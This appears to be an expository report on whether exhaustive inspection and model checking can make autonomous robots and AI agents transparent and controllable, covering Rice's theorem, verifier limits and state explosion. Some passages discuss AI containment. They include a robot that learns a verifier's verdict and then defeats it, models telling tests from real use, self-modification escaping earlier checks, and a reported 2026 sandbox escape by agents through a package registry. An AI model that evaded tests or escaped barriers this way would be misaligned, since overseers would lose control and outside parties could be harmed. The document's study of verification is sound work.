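# How far inspecting everything a program can do makes autonomous systems transparent and controllable

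## What inspecting everything a program can do means

Autonomous systems, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents that carry out office work, choose their own actions without a person directing each step. The people who rely on them cannot watch every decision, and often cannot tell why a system decided as it did. A system is opaque if its users or overseers cannot find out why it acts as it does or what it would do in new cases. One proposed remedy is inspection, in which engineers analyse everything a system can do, ideally before anyone switches it on, so that nobody has to depend on an opaque one.

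Inspecting everything a program can do appeals to people because a program is a finite text that anyone with access can copy and study, and a computer follows that text exactly. Hoare argued in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that every property of a program, and every consequence of running it in a given environment, can in principle be deduced from the text alone. He contrasted this with how programmers usually work, which is to try a program on a fair variety of cases and then believe that it will always work. He added that the deduction holds for a real computer only if the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates the text into machine instructions) behave as the reasoning assumes.

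"In principle" and "in a given environment" are large qualifications, and an earlier quarrel shows what hangs on the first of them.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He thought people found the saying comforting because they took it to mean that humans can interfere with a machine at any moment.

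His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. A simple game program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and uses those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen the factors, but the weights and tactics came from the program's learning, and having written the program did not help him play against it.

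Wiener granted the point most important to believers in inspection, that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they can build. But he objected that understanding might take longer than the machine's whole operation, or even generations, and then human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. An off switch is like the patient's muscles, since it lets the overseer act but gives him no information about when to do so. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can stop the line whenever he likes, but he still goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped it.

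Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He added that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*), except when the machine occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by the programmer's rules.

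Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was concerned with when anybody finds out what that behaviour will be. On checkers, both were right. The learned weights followed strictly from Samuel's rules and the record of games, yet a programmer could still lose to the program that used them. The dispute is entirely about what Samuel called "subsidiary", since a consequence can follow from a set of rules long before their author has worked it out.

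Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field neither a myth nor a threat to man, and Samuel (1981), in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But in the same draft he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A program can carry out a foolish instruction perfectly, and an inspector who checks only that it does what its author wrote will find no fault. This was Wiener's other worry in 1960, when he warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a fast machine is the one they really want.

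### Runs, behaviour and specifications

What inspection can establish depends on what the inspector examines. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) gives a simple model that this report uses throughout. In this model, a robot repeatedly reads signals from its input ports, computes for a limited time, and writes signals to its output ports. Doing nothing also counts as an output. An interaction is an input together with the robot's output in response.

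A *run* is one possible sequence of inputs a system receives and actions it takes. In the model a run goes on without end: (s₀, b₀), (s₁, b₁), and so forth, with s for the situation the robot meets and b for what it does. The *full behaviour* of a robot R is the set of all runs its program can produce, over every input it could meet. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write this set as L_R. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. It divides all conceivable runs into those it allows and those it forbids, and for a property P the allowed ones form the set L_P. The whole notion of a robot meeting a requirement then fits in one line:

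L_R ⊆ L_P

Robot R satisfies property P when every run of R is among the runs that P allows. P is a *semantic property*, which means it concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written. The paper's examples include "always drives in accordance with the traffic rules" and "always keeps to accepted rules of ethics". The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, no algorithm can decide such properties for every robot program.

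A single forbidden run makes the formula false, so a million good runs do not prove it true while others remain unexamined. A robot that never moves satisfies every requirement not to drive into things, so a useful specification must also include some work that the robot has to get done. L_R contains runs for the inputs the robot *could* meet, so writing it down requires assumptions about the robot's surroundings. A formula of this form applies to each run separately, so it cannot express a requirement that compares runs, such as that the robot would have served a different customer in the same way.

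Programs that stop and return an answer are simpler to specify. Hoare specified them with assertions about the values of variables before and after execution. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The specification requires a quotient q and a remainder r such that x = r + y × q, with r less than y, but only if the program finishes. When y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever and never returns an answer, so it still meets the specification. Hoare knew that his rules did not prove that a program stops. This gap is easy to see in a three-line program, but a similar one would be much harder to spot in a long specification for a robot.

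### A delivery robot with 384 states

The *state space* is the set of all the configurations a program and its modelled surroundings can be in. Take a small robot that carries parcels around one floor of a building. It has 3 modes (waiting, delivering, returning), 16 positions on a four-by-four grid, 4 battery levels, and 1 obstacle sensor that reads either "clear" or "obstacle". Any mode can go with any position, battery level and reading, so the count is

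3 × 16 × 4 × 2 = 384 states.

A person could read through a printed list of all 384 states in an afternoon. But suppose the programmer adds ten yes/no bits of memory, such as whether the robot holds a parcel, whether the last route was blocked, and whether someone has signed for the delivery. Each bit doubles the count, so ten bits multiply it by 1,024, giving 393,216 states. Another ten bring it past 400 million. These figures are upper limits, because the program may never reach some combinations, but finding out which ones requires further analysis.

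The robot has far more possible runs than states. With two possible sensor readings in each cycle, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of readings over a hundred cycles, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of runs grows without limit as cycles are added, but the number of states stays at 384 because the robot keeps returning to configurations it has been in before. Automatic search therefore works through states rather than runs.

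Suppose the specification is that the robot never drives forward in a cycle in which the sensor reads "obstacle", but the programmer has made the robot react one cycle late. One of its runs then begins (clear, forward), (clear, forward), (obstacle, forward), (obstacle, stop). The third interaction puts this run outside L_P, so the robot fails the specification even if it has crossed many empty corridors without trouble.

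With the delay repaired, the robot passes the inspection, but it may still drive into a glass door, because the specification refers to the sensor reading, which is "clear" in front of glass. The 384 states also don't include a wet floor or a child. If an engineer adds one pedestrian who can stand on any of the 16 positions, the original count rises to 6,144 states, and the inspection then covers pedestrians but still not glass. An inspection can be complete for a model, but how far the result applies to the building depends on what the engineer thought to include.

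### Four goals under one claim

If the engineers show that the specification allows every run of the robot, they have *assurance*, meaning they know that the system meets a stated requirement. The claim that inspection removes the need to depend on opaque systems also implies three other things, which do not automatically follow from assurance.

We may be able to inspect everything a program can do without understanding why it acts as it does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen count two robots as equivalent when they have the same full behaviour. Equivalent robots satisfy exactly the same specifications, even if one follows a dozen readable rules and the other a table with 393,216 entries that no one can make sense of. Hoare was more hopeful, and expected a proof to help explain "not only what is happening but why". This is plausible for people who can read proofs, when the proof follows the structure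 of a well-built program part by part.

*Power to intervene* is the ability to stop or correct the system. It depends on other things, such as a brake, a radio link and enough time to act. People can have this power without understanding the system, as when someone unplugs a machine that baffles them. They can also understand a machine perfectly and still be unable to stop it because it acts too quickly. Wiener's example of the ataxic patient applies here, because an overseer needs both a switch and timely warning that something is going wrong.

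The remaining element is *freedom from blind reliance*, which concerns the person more than the machine. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, describe a robot that provides health-care support to elderly people. A patient who distrusts it may refuse to use it and miss treatment, while one who trusts it too much may go on using it after it has broken down. They want trust to be calibrated, so that the user relies on the robot for what it can do and is aware of its limits. A proof in the manufacturer's files does little for the patient, because she then relies on the engineer's word instead of on the robot. That may be sensible, as it is when people cross bridges, but she still cannot see for herself what the robot can do.

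For this reason, "transparent" always means transparent to someone. Britain's research council for engineering included transparency in its Principles of Robotics, but worded it so loosely that online technical documentation would count. Theodorou and colleagues point out that the user would then have to find, read and understand the documentation, which for some groups of users will be as opaque as the robot. *Transparency* is best defined as the degree to which a given person can find out what a system does and why. A developer with the source code, an outside auditor and a patient can get different answers about the same machine.

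### Three kinds of system

The delivery robot runs a *hand-written decision program*. A person wrote the rule that sends it back to its charger when the battery is low, and the rule contains the words "battery" and "low", so a reader who finds it also finds something like a reason for the robot's behavior. Such programs can grow far beyond what one person can follow, but their parts still have meanings that a person gave them.

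People write only the general layout and training procedure of a *trained neural network*. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights that the procedure adjusts over many examples. Larger networks have millions or billions of these weights. As with any other program, the owner can read the finished network in full, down to the last digit of each weight, but no weight stands for "obstacle". Samuel's checkers player was an intermediate case, because the machine found the weights but each one belonged to a named factor that players would recognise. The number of possible inputs is also much larger for a neural network. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and a robot's camera produces far larger images. Many machines use a network to interpret the camera image and hand-written rules to decide how to respond.

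*Language-model agents that call tools* are the hardest systems to fit to the definitions. A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. In an agent, an ordinary program treats parts of the model's output as requests to search the web, send a message or execute code, and feeds the results back to the model as input. That input can include web pages written by strangers and replies to the agent's own messages, so "every input it could meet" means almost any text. An agent with permission to execute code can also write new programs and start them. Hoare's deduction begins from the text of the program, but part of that text does not exist until the agent is running.

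## What no general procedure can decide about a program

A program's behaviour follows from its text, as Hoare pointed out, but no tool can carry out the deduction automatically in every case. For nearly every specification that concerns behaviour, whether a program meets it is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. Such an algorithm would always have to finish, answering "yes" if every run meets the specification and "no" if some run does not. The proof is short, and its details matter because several authors have drawn conclusions from it that it does not support.

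### The halting problem

The proof starts from the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever, which Alan Turing settled in an equivalent form in 1936. Running the program answers the question only if the program stops. A program still running after an hour may stop in the next minute or never, and even tiny programs can take a very long time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a Turing machine (the simplest standard model of a computer) with five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. A machine with six states that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

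Suppose a program D takes the text of any program and an input for it, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer can then use D to write another program, G, which takes the text of a program and runs D to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If D outputs "stops", G goes into an endless loop, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops.

When G runs on its own text, it runs forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how D works, so a faster computer or a cleverer method would not help.

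### Rice's theorem

A *reduction* carries this result over to safety. It shows that anyone who could answer the safety question could also answer the halting question. Take an unknown program A and an input I, and write a new program B with two instructions:

1. Run A on input I.
2. Do something unsafe.

The example comes from *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a note by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. B has to run A as a simulation with no effect on the outside world, since otherwise A might do something unsafe before it stops. B then reaches its unsafe second instruction only if A stops on I, so B is unsafe exactly when A stops. A tool that could read any program and determine whether it ever does something unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, without anyone running B.

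Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same holds for every semantic property that is *non-trivial*, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. Call the property P, and consider a silent program, which runs forever without doing anything. If the silent program lacks P, choose any program Y that has P, and write a new program that first simulates A on I and then behaves like Y. If A stops, the new program behaves like Y and has P. If A runs forever, it behaves like the silent program and lacks P. So anyone who can decide P can decide whether A stops. If the silent program has P, as it does when P is "never does anything unsafe", choose a Y that lacks P, and the same argument works with the answers exchanged.

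A tool can, however, easily check properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines or contains a loop. Some compilers use checks on the text to reject any program that might, for example, add a number to a name. They also reject some harmless programs, but the ones they accept are free of that fault.

The theorem also leaves out a difference between the two possible answers. An unsafe program will eventually do the unsafe thing if it is watched for long enough, but a million safe steps do not show that the next will be safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His program tests one even number after another and opens a safe if it finds an exception. Certifying that it will never open the safe would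 mean proving the conjecture, and tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with it. For the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer, Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can reliably confirm either compliance or violation. A customer who has waited all day may still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer does not guarantee that the next will get an answer.

Even a language model trained on every known attack cannot reliably tell whether a program is safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (the symbols are logicians' labels for claims about all cases and claims that some case exists), analyse a loop in which a statistical model proposes attacks and an exact check tries each one. When the loop reports that an attack works, it is always right. If it stops after a computable number of attempts and declares the program safe, it is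 wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. A better model is still useful because it finds more of the attacks in the same number of attempts.

Undecidability is a worst-case result, and the programs in these proofs are contrived. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This suggests that an engineer can learn little about a particular program from the theorem alone. It does not show that real programs are easy to check, because random programs are a poor sample of what engineers write.

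### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and may return an answer, whereas the robots in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model run in cycles and never finish. The code for each cycle contains no loops, which keeps the cycle short, and if a cycle fails to complete normally, the robot idles and goes on to the next. Because these robots cannot get stuck, the theorem does not carry over to them directly.

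Wiedermann and van Leeuwen bring the halting problem back by spreading it over many cycles. A robot can simulate an unknown program in the background, a few instructions at a time, and change its behaviour if the simulated program ever stops. They use two constructions, both of which involve an idle robot that does nothing visible:

- *Late start.* The robot idles while the simulation runs. If the simulated program stops, the robot begins to behave like some other robot N.
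- *Early stop.* The robot behaves like some robot M while the simulation runs. If the simulated program stops, the robot idles from then on.

The constructions are useful only if the change of behaviour determines whether the robot satisfies the property P. The theorem therefore covers only properties that meet two conditions, which are called *regular*. First, if a run violates P, it must still violate P when any finite period of idling is added before it. Second, if idling forever violates P, then any finite period of activity followed by idling forever must also violate P. Some properties of the delivery robot meet these conditions and others don't.

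| Property | Does a violation survive a late start? | Does a violation by idling survive earlier activity? | Regular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drives forward when the sensor reads "obstacle" | Yes | Yes, since idling never violates it | Yes |
| Delivers parcels again and again without end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivers at least one parcel | Yes | No, one earlier delivery is enough | No |
| Does not move in its first ten cycles | No, ten idle cycles excuse it | Yes, since idling never violates it | No |

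Requirements of the form "never do X" qualify as long as an idle robot doesn't do X. "Do X at least once" does not qualify, because a robot that delivers one parcel and then idles forever satisfies it. That property is still undecidable, however. We can prove this by changing the argument slightly, so that the robot idles until the simulated program stops and then delivers a parcel. But the ten-cycle property is decidable, because two possible sensor readings give only 1,024 sequences in ten cycles, and an inspector can try them all. The theorem would therefore be false without some condition like regularity.

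Theorem 1 in the paper states that an algorithm can decide a regular property only if the property is trivial. Take the requirement never to drive forward when the sensor reads "obstacle", and let N be a reckless robot that always drives forward. For any program e, an engineer can build a late-start robot M(e) that idles while it simulates e running on its own text, and that turns into N if e stops. The result is

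M(e) satisfies P ⟺ e never stops.

An algorithm that decided P for every robot would decide the halting problem. If idling violates P, as it does when P requires endless deliveries, the engineer uses the early-stop construction with a well-behaved robot M. In both cases, the robot complies exactly when the program never stops, which nobody can confirm by waiting. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that no procedure can list all the compliant robots without also listing some that don't comply.

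The theorem assumes that the robots have unlimited computing power or can run the simulation on an outside computer that does. The delivery robot's 384 states are too few to hold the simulation, so the theorem does not apply to it unless somebody connects it to such a computer.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also say that being ethical or legal is "easily seen" to be a regular property, but this is too hasty for traffic law. A car that drives past a stop sign without halting breaks the law, but the same car obeys it if it first idles at the sign for a few cycles, because it has then halted. The undecidability result still holds, because the proof needs only one robot that commits an offence however long it idles first, such as driving into pedestrians.

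### Verifiers that also watch the robot

An inspector who has the program can also test the robot. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen model this with a verifier that has the robot's complete program, chooses the situations the robot meets, and after finitely many rounds answers "yes" or "no" to whether the robot has a given property. The verifier does not have to be an algorithm. Their Theorem 2 shows that if the property is regular and non-trivial, no such verifier is right about every robot.

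The proof uses a robot that waits for the verifier's verdict and then makes it false. For the obstacle requirement, the robot idles while the verifier runs. If the verifier returns "yes", the robot then drives into obstacles. If it returns "no", the robot idles forever and so never breaks the requirement.

This works only under the strong assumptions that the robot can follow the verifier's progress and learn the verdict. The theorem does not cover an examiner who tests a copy of the robot and withholds the result. However, a system that can tell a test from ordinary use, as some language models can, has part of the information it would need.

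The verifier must also give the same verdict whichever test it chooses. Suppose it would return "no" after one test and "yes" after another. In the run that follows the "yes", the robot drives into obstacles. One such run is enough to violate the requirement, so the "no" was correct. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit that this consistency requirement is quite strong, but consider it necessary for verifiers to be reliable.

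An inspector could also refuse every robot whose program reacts to the verdict. She would be wrong about the robot in the proof, which idles harmlessly after a refusal, but she would not let a dangerous machine into the building. A *sound* checker never approves a faulty system, and a *complete* one approves every correct system. The two theorems rule out checkers that are both sound and complete and always reach a verdict. A checker that turns away some good robots can still be sound, and Pérez-Acle's positive result is of this kind. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse.

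From their theorems Wiedermann and van Leeuwen infer the "intrinsic non-transparency of robot programs", and say that inspecting and testing them offers no advantage in deciding their non-trivial semantic properties. As a description of the whole class of programs, this is fair. For a single robot it doesn't follow. An engineer who reads the 384 states of the delivery robot learns exactly which requirements it meets, and the theorem takes nothing away from that. The authors' own recommendation is more useful than the slogan, since they call for methods that make a system correct by construction. (They also conclude that "ethical governors", which check a robot's actions as it works, are impossible, but such a device can block an action without predicting the robot's whole future.)

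### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The best-known attempt to draw a practical conclusion from Rice's theorem is a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which circulated from 2016 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They define a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether a program R, running on input D, will harm humans, and use the two-instruction program above to show that no algorithm computes it. They then consider a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds, and assume that it can simulate any program, takes input as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one operation that harms humans. From this they conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

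Newspapers reported the paper as a proof that safe AI is impossible, and CSER replied on 25 February 2021. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has been proved. Engineers can also write code that is easy to check, for instance by not letting it run arbitrary subroutines. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

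Rice's theorem does not apply to a single fixed program. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) mistakenly holds that the theorem keeps its force even when the class of programs shrinks to one. Whether one fixed program is safe has a single correct answer, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right. That makes the question decidable in the technical sense, but nobody may know which algorithm to believe, as with the Goldbach program. An engineer needs a proof about her particular system, and Rice's theorem does not rule one out. She may still fail to find it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and she has to find out case by case whether the one she needs is among them.

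Alfonseca and colleagues agree that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that anyone could restrict a superintelligence in this way and still have it help with epidemics or climate change. The dispute is therefore over whether a system can be both very capable and checkable, which computability theory does not settle. Being able to compute anything is also different from being able to do anything. Their proof relies on this difference, because in it the unknown program runs in isolation, where it cannot hurt anybody. A machine could likewise simulate arbitrary programs behind a barrier that lets only certain outputs through. Engineers would then have to prove something about the barrier rather than about every program behind it.

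CSER doubted that a capable machine would need to run arbitrary programs. By 2026, language-model agents routinely wrote and ran their own code, so developers had largely given up this restriction and relied on barriers instead. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were working on hacking exercises in an isolated environment. According to Kang and Kim, the agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the barrier, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses. Passing tests does not prove how a component will behave on every input, even when the component is small. CSER had also conceded that a complex program can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and called this "a great potential source of risk".

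### An argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that would affect even single decisions. He encodes one decision as a string x containing the input, the system's output and the policy the output must satisfy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

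Hasan's theorem states that no fixed, sound proof system can prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n" once n is large enough. Suppose there were such proofs for arbitrarily large n. A short program could go through all proofs in order until it found one for a given n, and then print the x in it. The program needs to contain little more than the number n, which takes only about log n digits. For large n, x would therefore have a description shorter than n, so the proved statement would be false, which is impossible in a sound system.

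The proof is sound, but the unprovability comes only from the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove statements of the form "K(x) is greater than n" once n passes some threshold, and adding "x complies" to an unprovable statement leaves it unprovable. Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant decisions whose complexity exceeds a given bound. That does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a decision complies without proving anything about its complexity.

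Suppose the policy is that the delivery robot must not exceed walking pace. The record of each decision contains a speed and a camera image, which may be as irregular as a million coin tosses. A checker can prove that any compliant record complies by comparing the speed with the limit, however complex the image is. Hasan's own remedy also conflicts with his corollary. He proposes that a system attach a proof of compliance to each decision, which would be pointless if the decision's complexity prevented such proofs from existing.

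The only policies for which no verifier can certify every compliant program are those whose compliance no algorithm can always confirm, such as "this program never opens the safe". For these policies, a version of the complexity claim does hold. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook n bits long leaves out some compliant program of about n bits. A longer rulebook admits more compliant programs, but never all of them.

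### Systems made of checkable parts

If undecidability arises from allowing arbitrary programs, engineers can restrict which programs they build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a finite set of components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them are guaranteed to have the proven properties. The method will exclude many good systems, but engineers don't have to use those.

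Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network without loops, which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. An inspector could in principle run the network on each one and pass the output to a "judge", a program that checks whether it is acceptable. Whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output is therefore decidable, but for any realistic L there are far too many inputs to check. Even for the small grey images mentioned earlier, L is 6,272. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing anything it rejects with a harmless default. These replacements make the system less useful, and somebody still has to write the judge, which is the hard part when the requirement is as vague as acting in people's interests.

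The difficulty returns with agents. A language model that produces one reply of limited length always stops, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and the number of calls may have no limit. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They add that halting does not by itself make a system safe.

However, their claim that halting makes other properties decidable holds only if the input or the running time is also limited. For example, a program could read a number n, simulate an unknown program for n steps, and do something unsafe if the unknown program has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe for all n if and only if the unknown program never stops. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots are another example. They finish every cycle in bounded time, but their behaviour over endless cycles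 is still undecidable.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed finite system is safe. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every requirement, whether it holds in all finite systems. Gumbau thinks this matters even to an engineer inspecting a single robot, because an advanced system could rewrite itself, and the guarantee would then have to cover whatever it became.

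He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For certain rules and properties, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change keeps it safe if it was safe and unsafe if it was unsafe. He then infers that no algorithm can tell, for a program already known to be safe, whether its successor will be safe. His own example contradicts this inference. A program in the example counts as "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces successors that give no answer for any input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always prints "no" is always correct. The example is undecidable because no algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe, but he assumes this is already known when he draws the inference.

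A different example supports what Gumbau wanted to show. A robot stores a text but never uses it. Its next version will simulate the text as a program and open the safe if the simulation stops. The present version is plainly safe, but the next one is safe exactly if the stored program never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every text. An inspector who approves the present version has therefore learned nothing about the next one unless the designers limit the changes the robot can make. Gumbau discusses one such limit, which is to make the robot stop after every change and wait for a new check. This takes time, and some safe changes will fail the check because their proofs are too long.

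### What finiteness changes

Every real robot has a finite memory. If it also receives one of finitely many inputs in each cycle, its state space is finite, and an algorithm can in principle decide whether it ever drives forward when the sensor reads "obstacle". An algorithm can also decide whether a closed program with finitely many states halts, because the program either stops or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever. Self-modification makes no difference as long as the program stays in the same fixed memory, since rewriting itself is then just another change of state. Undecidability returns if the robot can keep adding memory or pass work to other machines.

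A decidable question can still take too much computation to answer in practice. Gumbau compares this to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions and a correct answer for each, though nobody can work through them all. He also shows that checking even one fixed finite system can be *PSPACE-hard* in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Those include problems for which every known method may take an astronomical amount of time. He notes that this does not make every requirement hard to check.

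A time limit helps no more than a memory limit does. If a requirement covers only the first T steps of a program, a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it meets the requirement. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can take far fewer than T steps on every program. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then uses the remaining steps to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

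Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system to around 2⁸⁰ possible states so that checking it stays practical. Ten bytes of memory are enough to reach that number, while a machine with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 states. Even 2⁸⁰ states are far too many to list one at a time, since a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 38 million years.

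## Searching every state of a decision-making program

A computer can search the delivery robot's 384 states in a fraction of a second. *Model checking* is an automatic search through all reachable states of a finite model for a violation of a specification. An engineer supplies the model and the specification, and the tool either reports that the specification holds or returns a *counterexample*, a run that violates it. If the search finishes, its answer is correct for the model. The hard part is building a model small enough to search but close enough to the real machine.

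### From a model to a counterexample

To build a model, the engineer decides what makes up a state and which steps lead from one state to the next. Suppose the delivery robot works along a corridor of four squares, with the parcel store at square 1 and a customer's door at square 4. It waits at square 1 until a parcel arrives and then starts delivering. While delivering, it moves forward one square whenever its sensor reads "clear". At square 4 it hands over the parcel, switches to returning and drives back to square 1 to wait again. None of these rules uses the battery level, so the engineer leaves it out, which cuts the number of states from 384 to 96. She can't predict what the sensor will read, so her model allows both readings in every cycle.

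Suppose the programmer made a mistake in the rule for obstacles. When the sensor reads "obstacle", a delivering robot backs up one square and then tries the same way again.

The engineer writes her requirement in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", that is, now and at every later moment, and ◇ means "eventually", now or at some later moment. The earlier requirement about obstacles becomes □(obstacle → ¬forward), where the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Delivering parcels again and again without end becomes □◇delivered. The requirement that will expose the new mistake is

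□(delivering → ◇returning)

It means that whenever the robot is delivering, it eventually hands over the parcel and starts back.

The tool begins at the robot's starting state, works out every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and keeps a list so that it never explores the same state twice. It reaches only 14 of the 96 states, because the robot never leaves the corridor and never waits at square 3, for example. To violate a requirement of the form "always not X", one reachable bad state is enough. A requirement with "eventually" fails only on a run that continues forever without the awaited event. In a finite model such a run has to come back to an earlier state, so the tool looks for a loop in which the robot is delivering the whole time. It finds this one:

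1. Waiting at square 1, sensor reads "clear".
2. Delivering at square 1, sensor reads "clear".
3. Delivering at square 2, sensor reads "clear".
4. Delivering at square 3, sensor reads "obstacle". The robot backs up, and the run continues from line 3 forever.

If somebody left a trolley in front of the customer's door, the robot would drive up to it, back away until the sensor read "clear", and repeat this until the battery ran out.

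The engineer changes the rule so that the robot stays where it is until the sensor reads "clear", and repeats the search. The tool returns a new counterexample, in which the sensor reads "obstacle" in every cycle and the robot never moves. No robot could deliver anything in such a corridor, so she adds the assumption □◇clear, which means that the sensor will read "clear" again and again. The repaired robot passes, because it moves one square closer to the door at every "clear" reading and never moves back. The faulty robot would still fail, since the sensor in its loop reads "clear" every second cycle. But the result now depends on an assumption about the building, which would be false if a trolley blocked the corridor and nobody moved it.

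### State explosion and its remedies

The corridor model is small partly because it has only one robot. Pecheur's slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, give the general rule that K processes with N states each can have up to N^K joint states. Two delivery robots with 384 states each have up to 147,456 joint states, and ten have up to about 7 × 10²⁵. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. In practice, it makes the tool run out of memory and stop without a verdict.

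Engineers can reduce the search in several ways, each with a drawback. The most common is *abstraction*, which removes detail from the model and can hide faults. For example, if another part of the program sends the robot home when the battery is low, a model without the battery will never include a run in which the robot turns round just before the customer's door. A safer kind of abstraction replaces a detail with a free choice, as the engineer did with the sensor readings. The model can then do everything the program can do, and perhaps more. A requirement that holds for every run of such a model also holds for the program, but a counterexample may be a false alarm, because the program may be unable to produce that run.

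*Symbolic model checking* uses formulas to represent whole sets of states. The formula "delivering and not at square 1" describes 120 of the robot's 384 states, and the tool can compute where all 120 lead in one operation. Pecheur reports that symbolic tools can handle 10⁵⁰ states or more, far beyond the 2⁸⁰ that a computer could never list one at a time. On a small sample from a spacecraft's planning software, a symbolic tool took about 0.05 seconds, while two tools that list states individually took about 30 seconds. A symbolic tool's running time is hard to predict because it depends on how large the formulas grow, and in the worst case they grow exponentially.

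*Partial-order reduction* avoids trying different orders of steps that don't affect one another. If ten robots on ten separate floors each take one step, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, but all of these lead to the same joint state, so the tool can follow just one. With this method, the engineer can't check requirements about what happens in the next step. It also saves little work when processes constantly read and change the same data, which is where many faults arise.

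A *bounded search* examines only runs up to a certain length, and a partial search covers only some of the states. Either can find real faults, but if it finds none, the rest of the model may still contain some. *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* describes an aircraft specification with too many states for a complete search. The engineers ran a partial search instead, which found some subtle errors.

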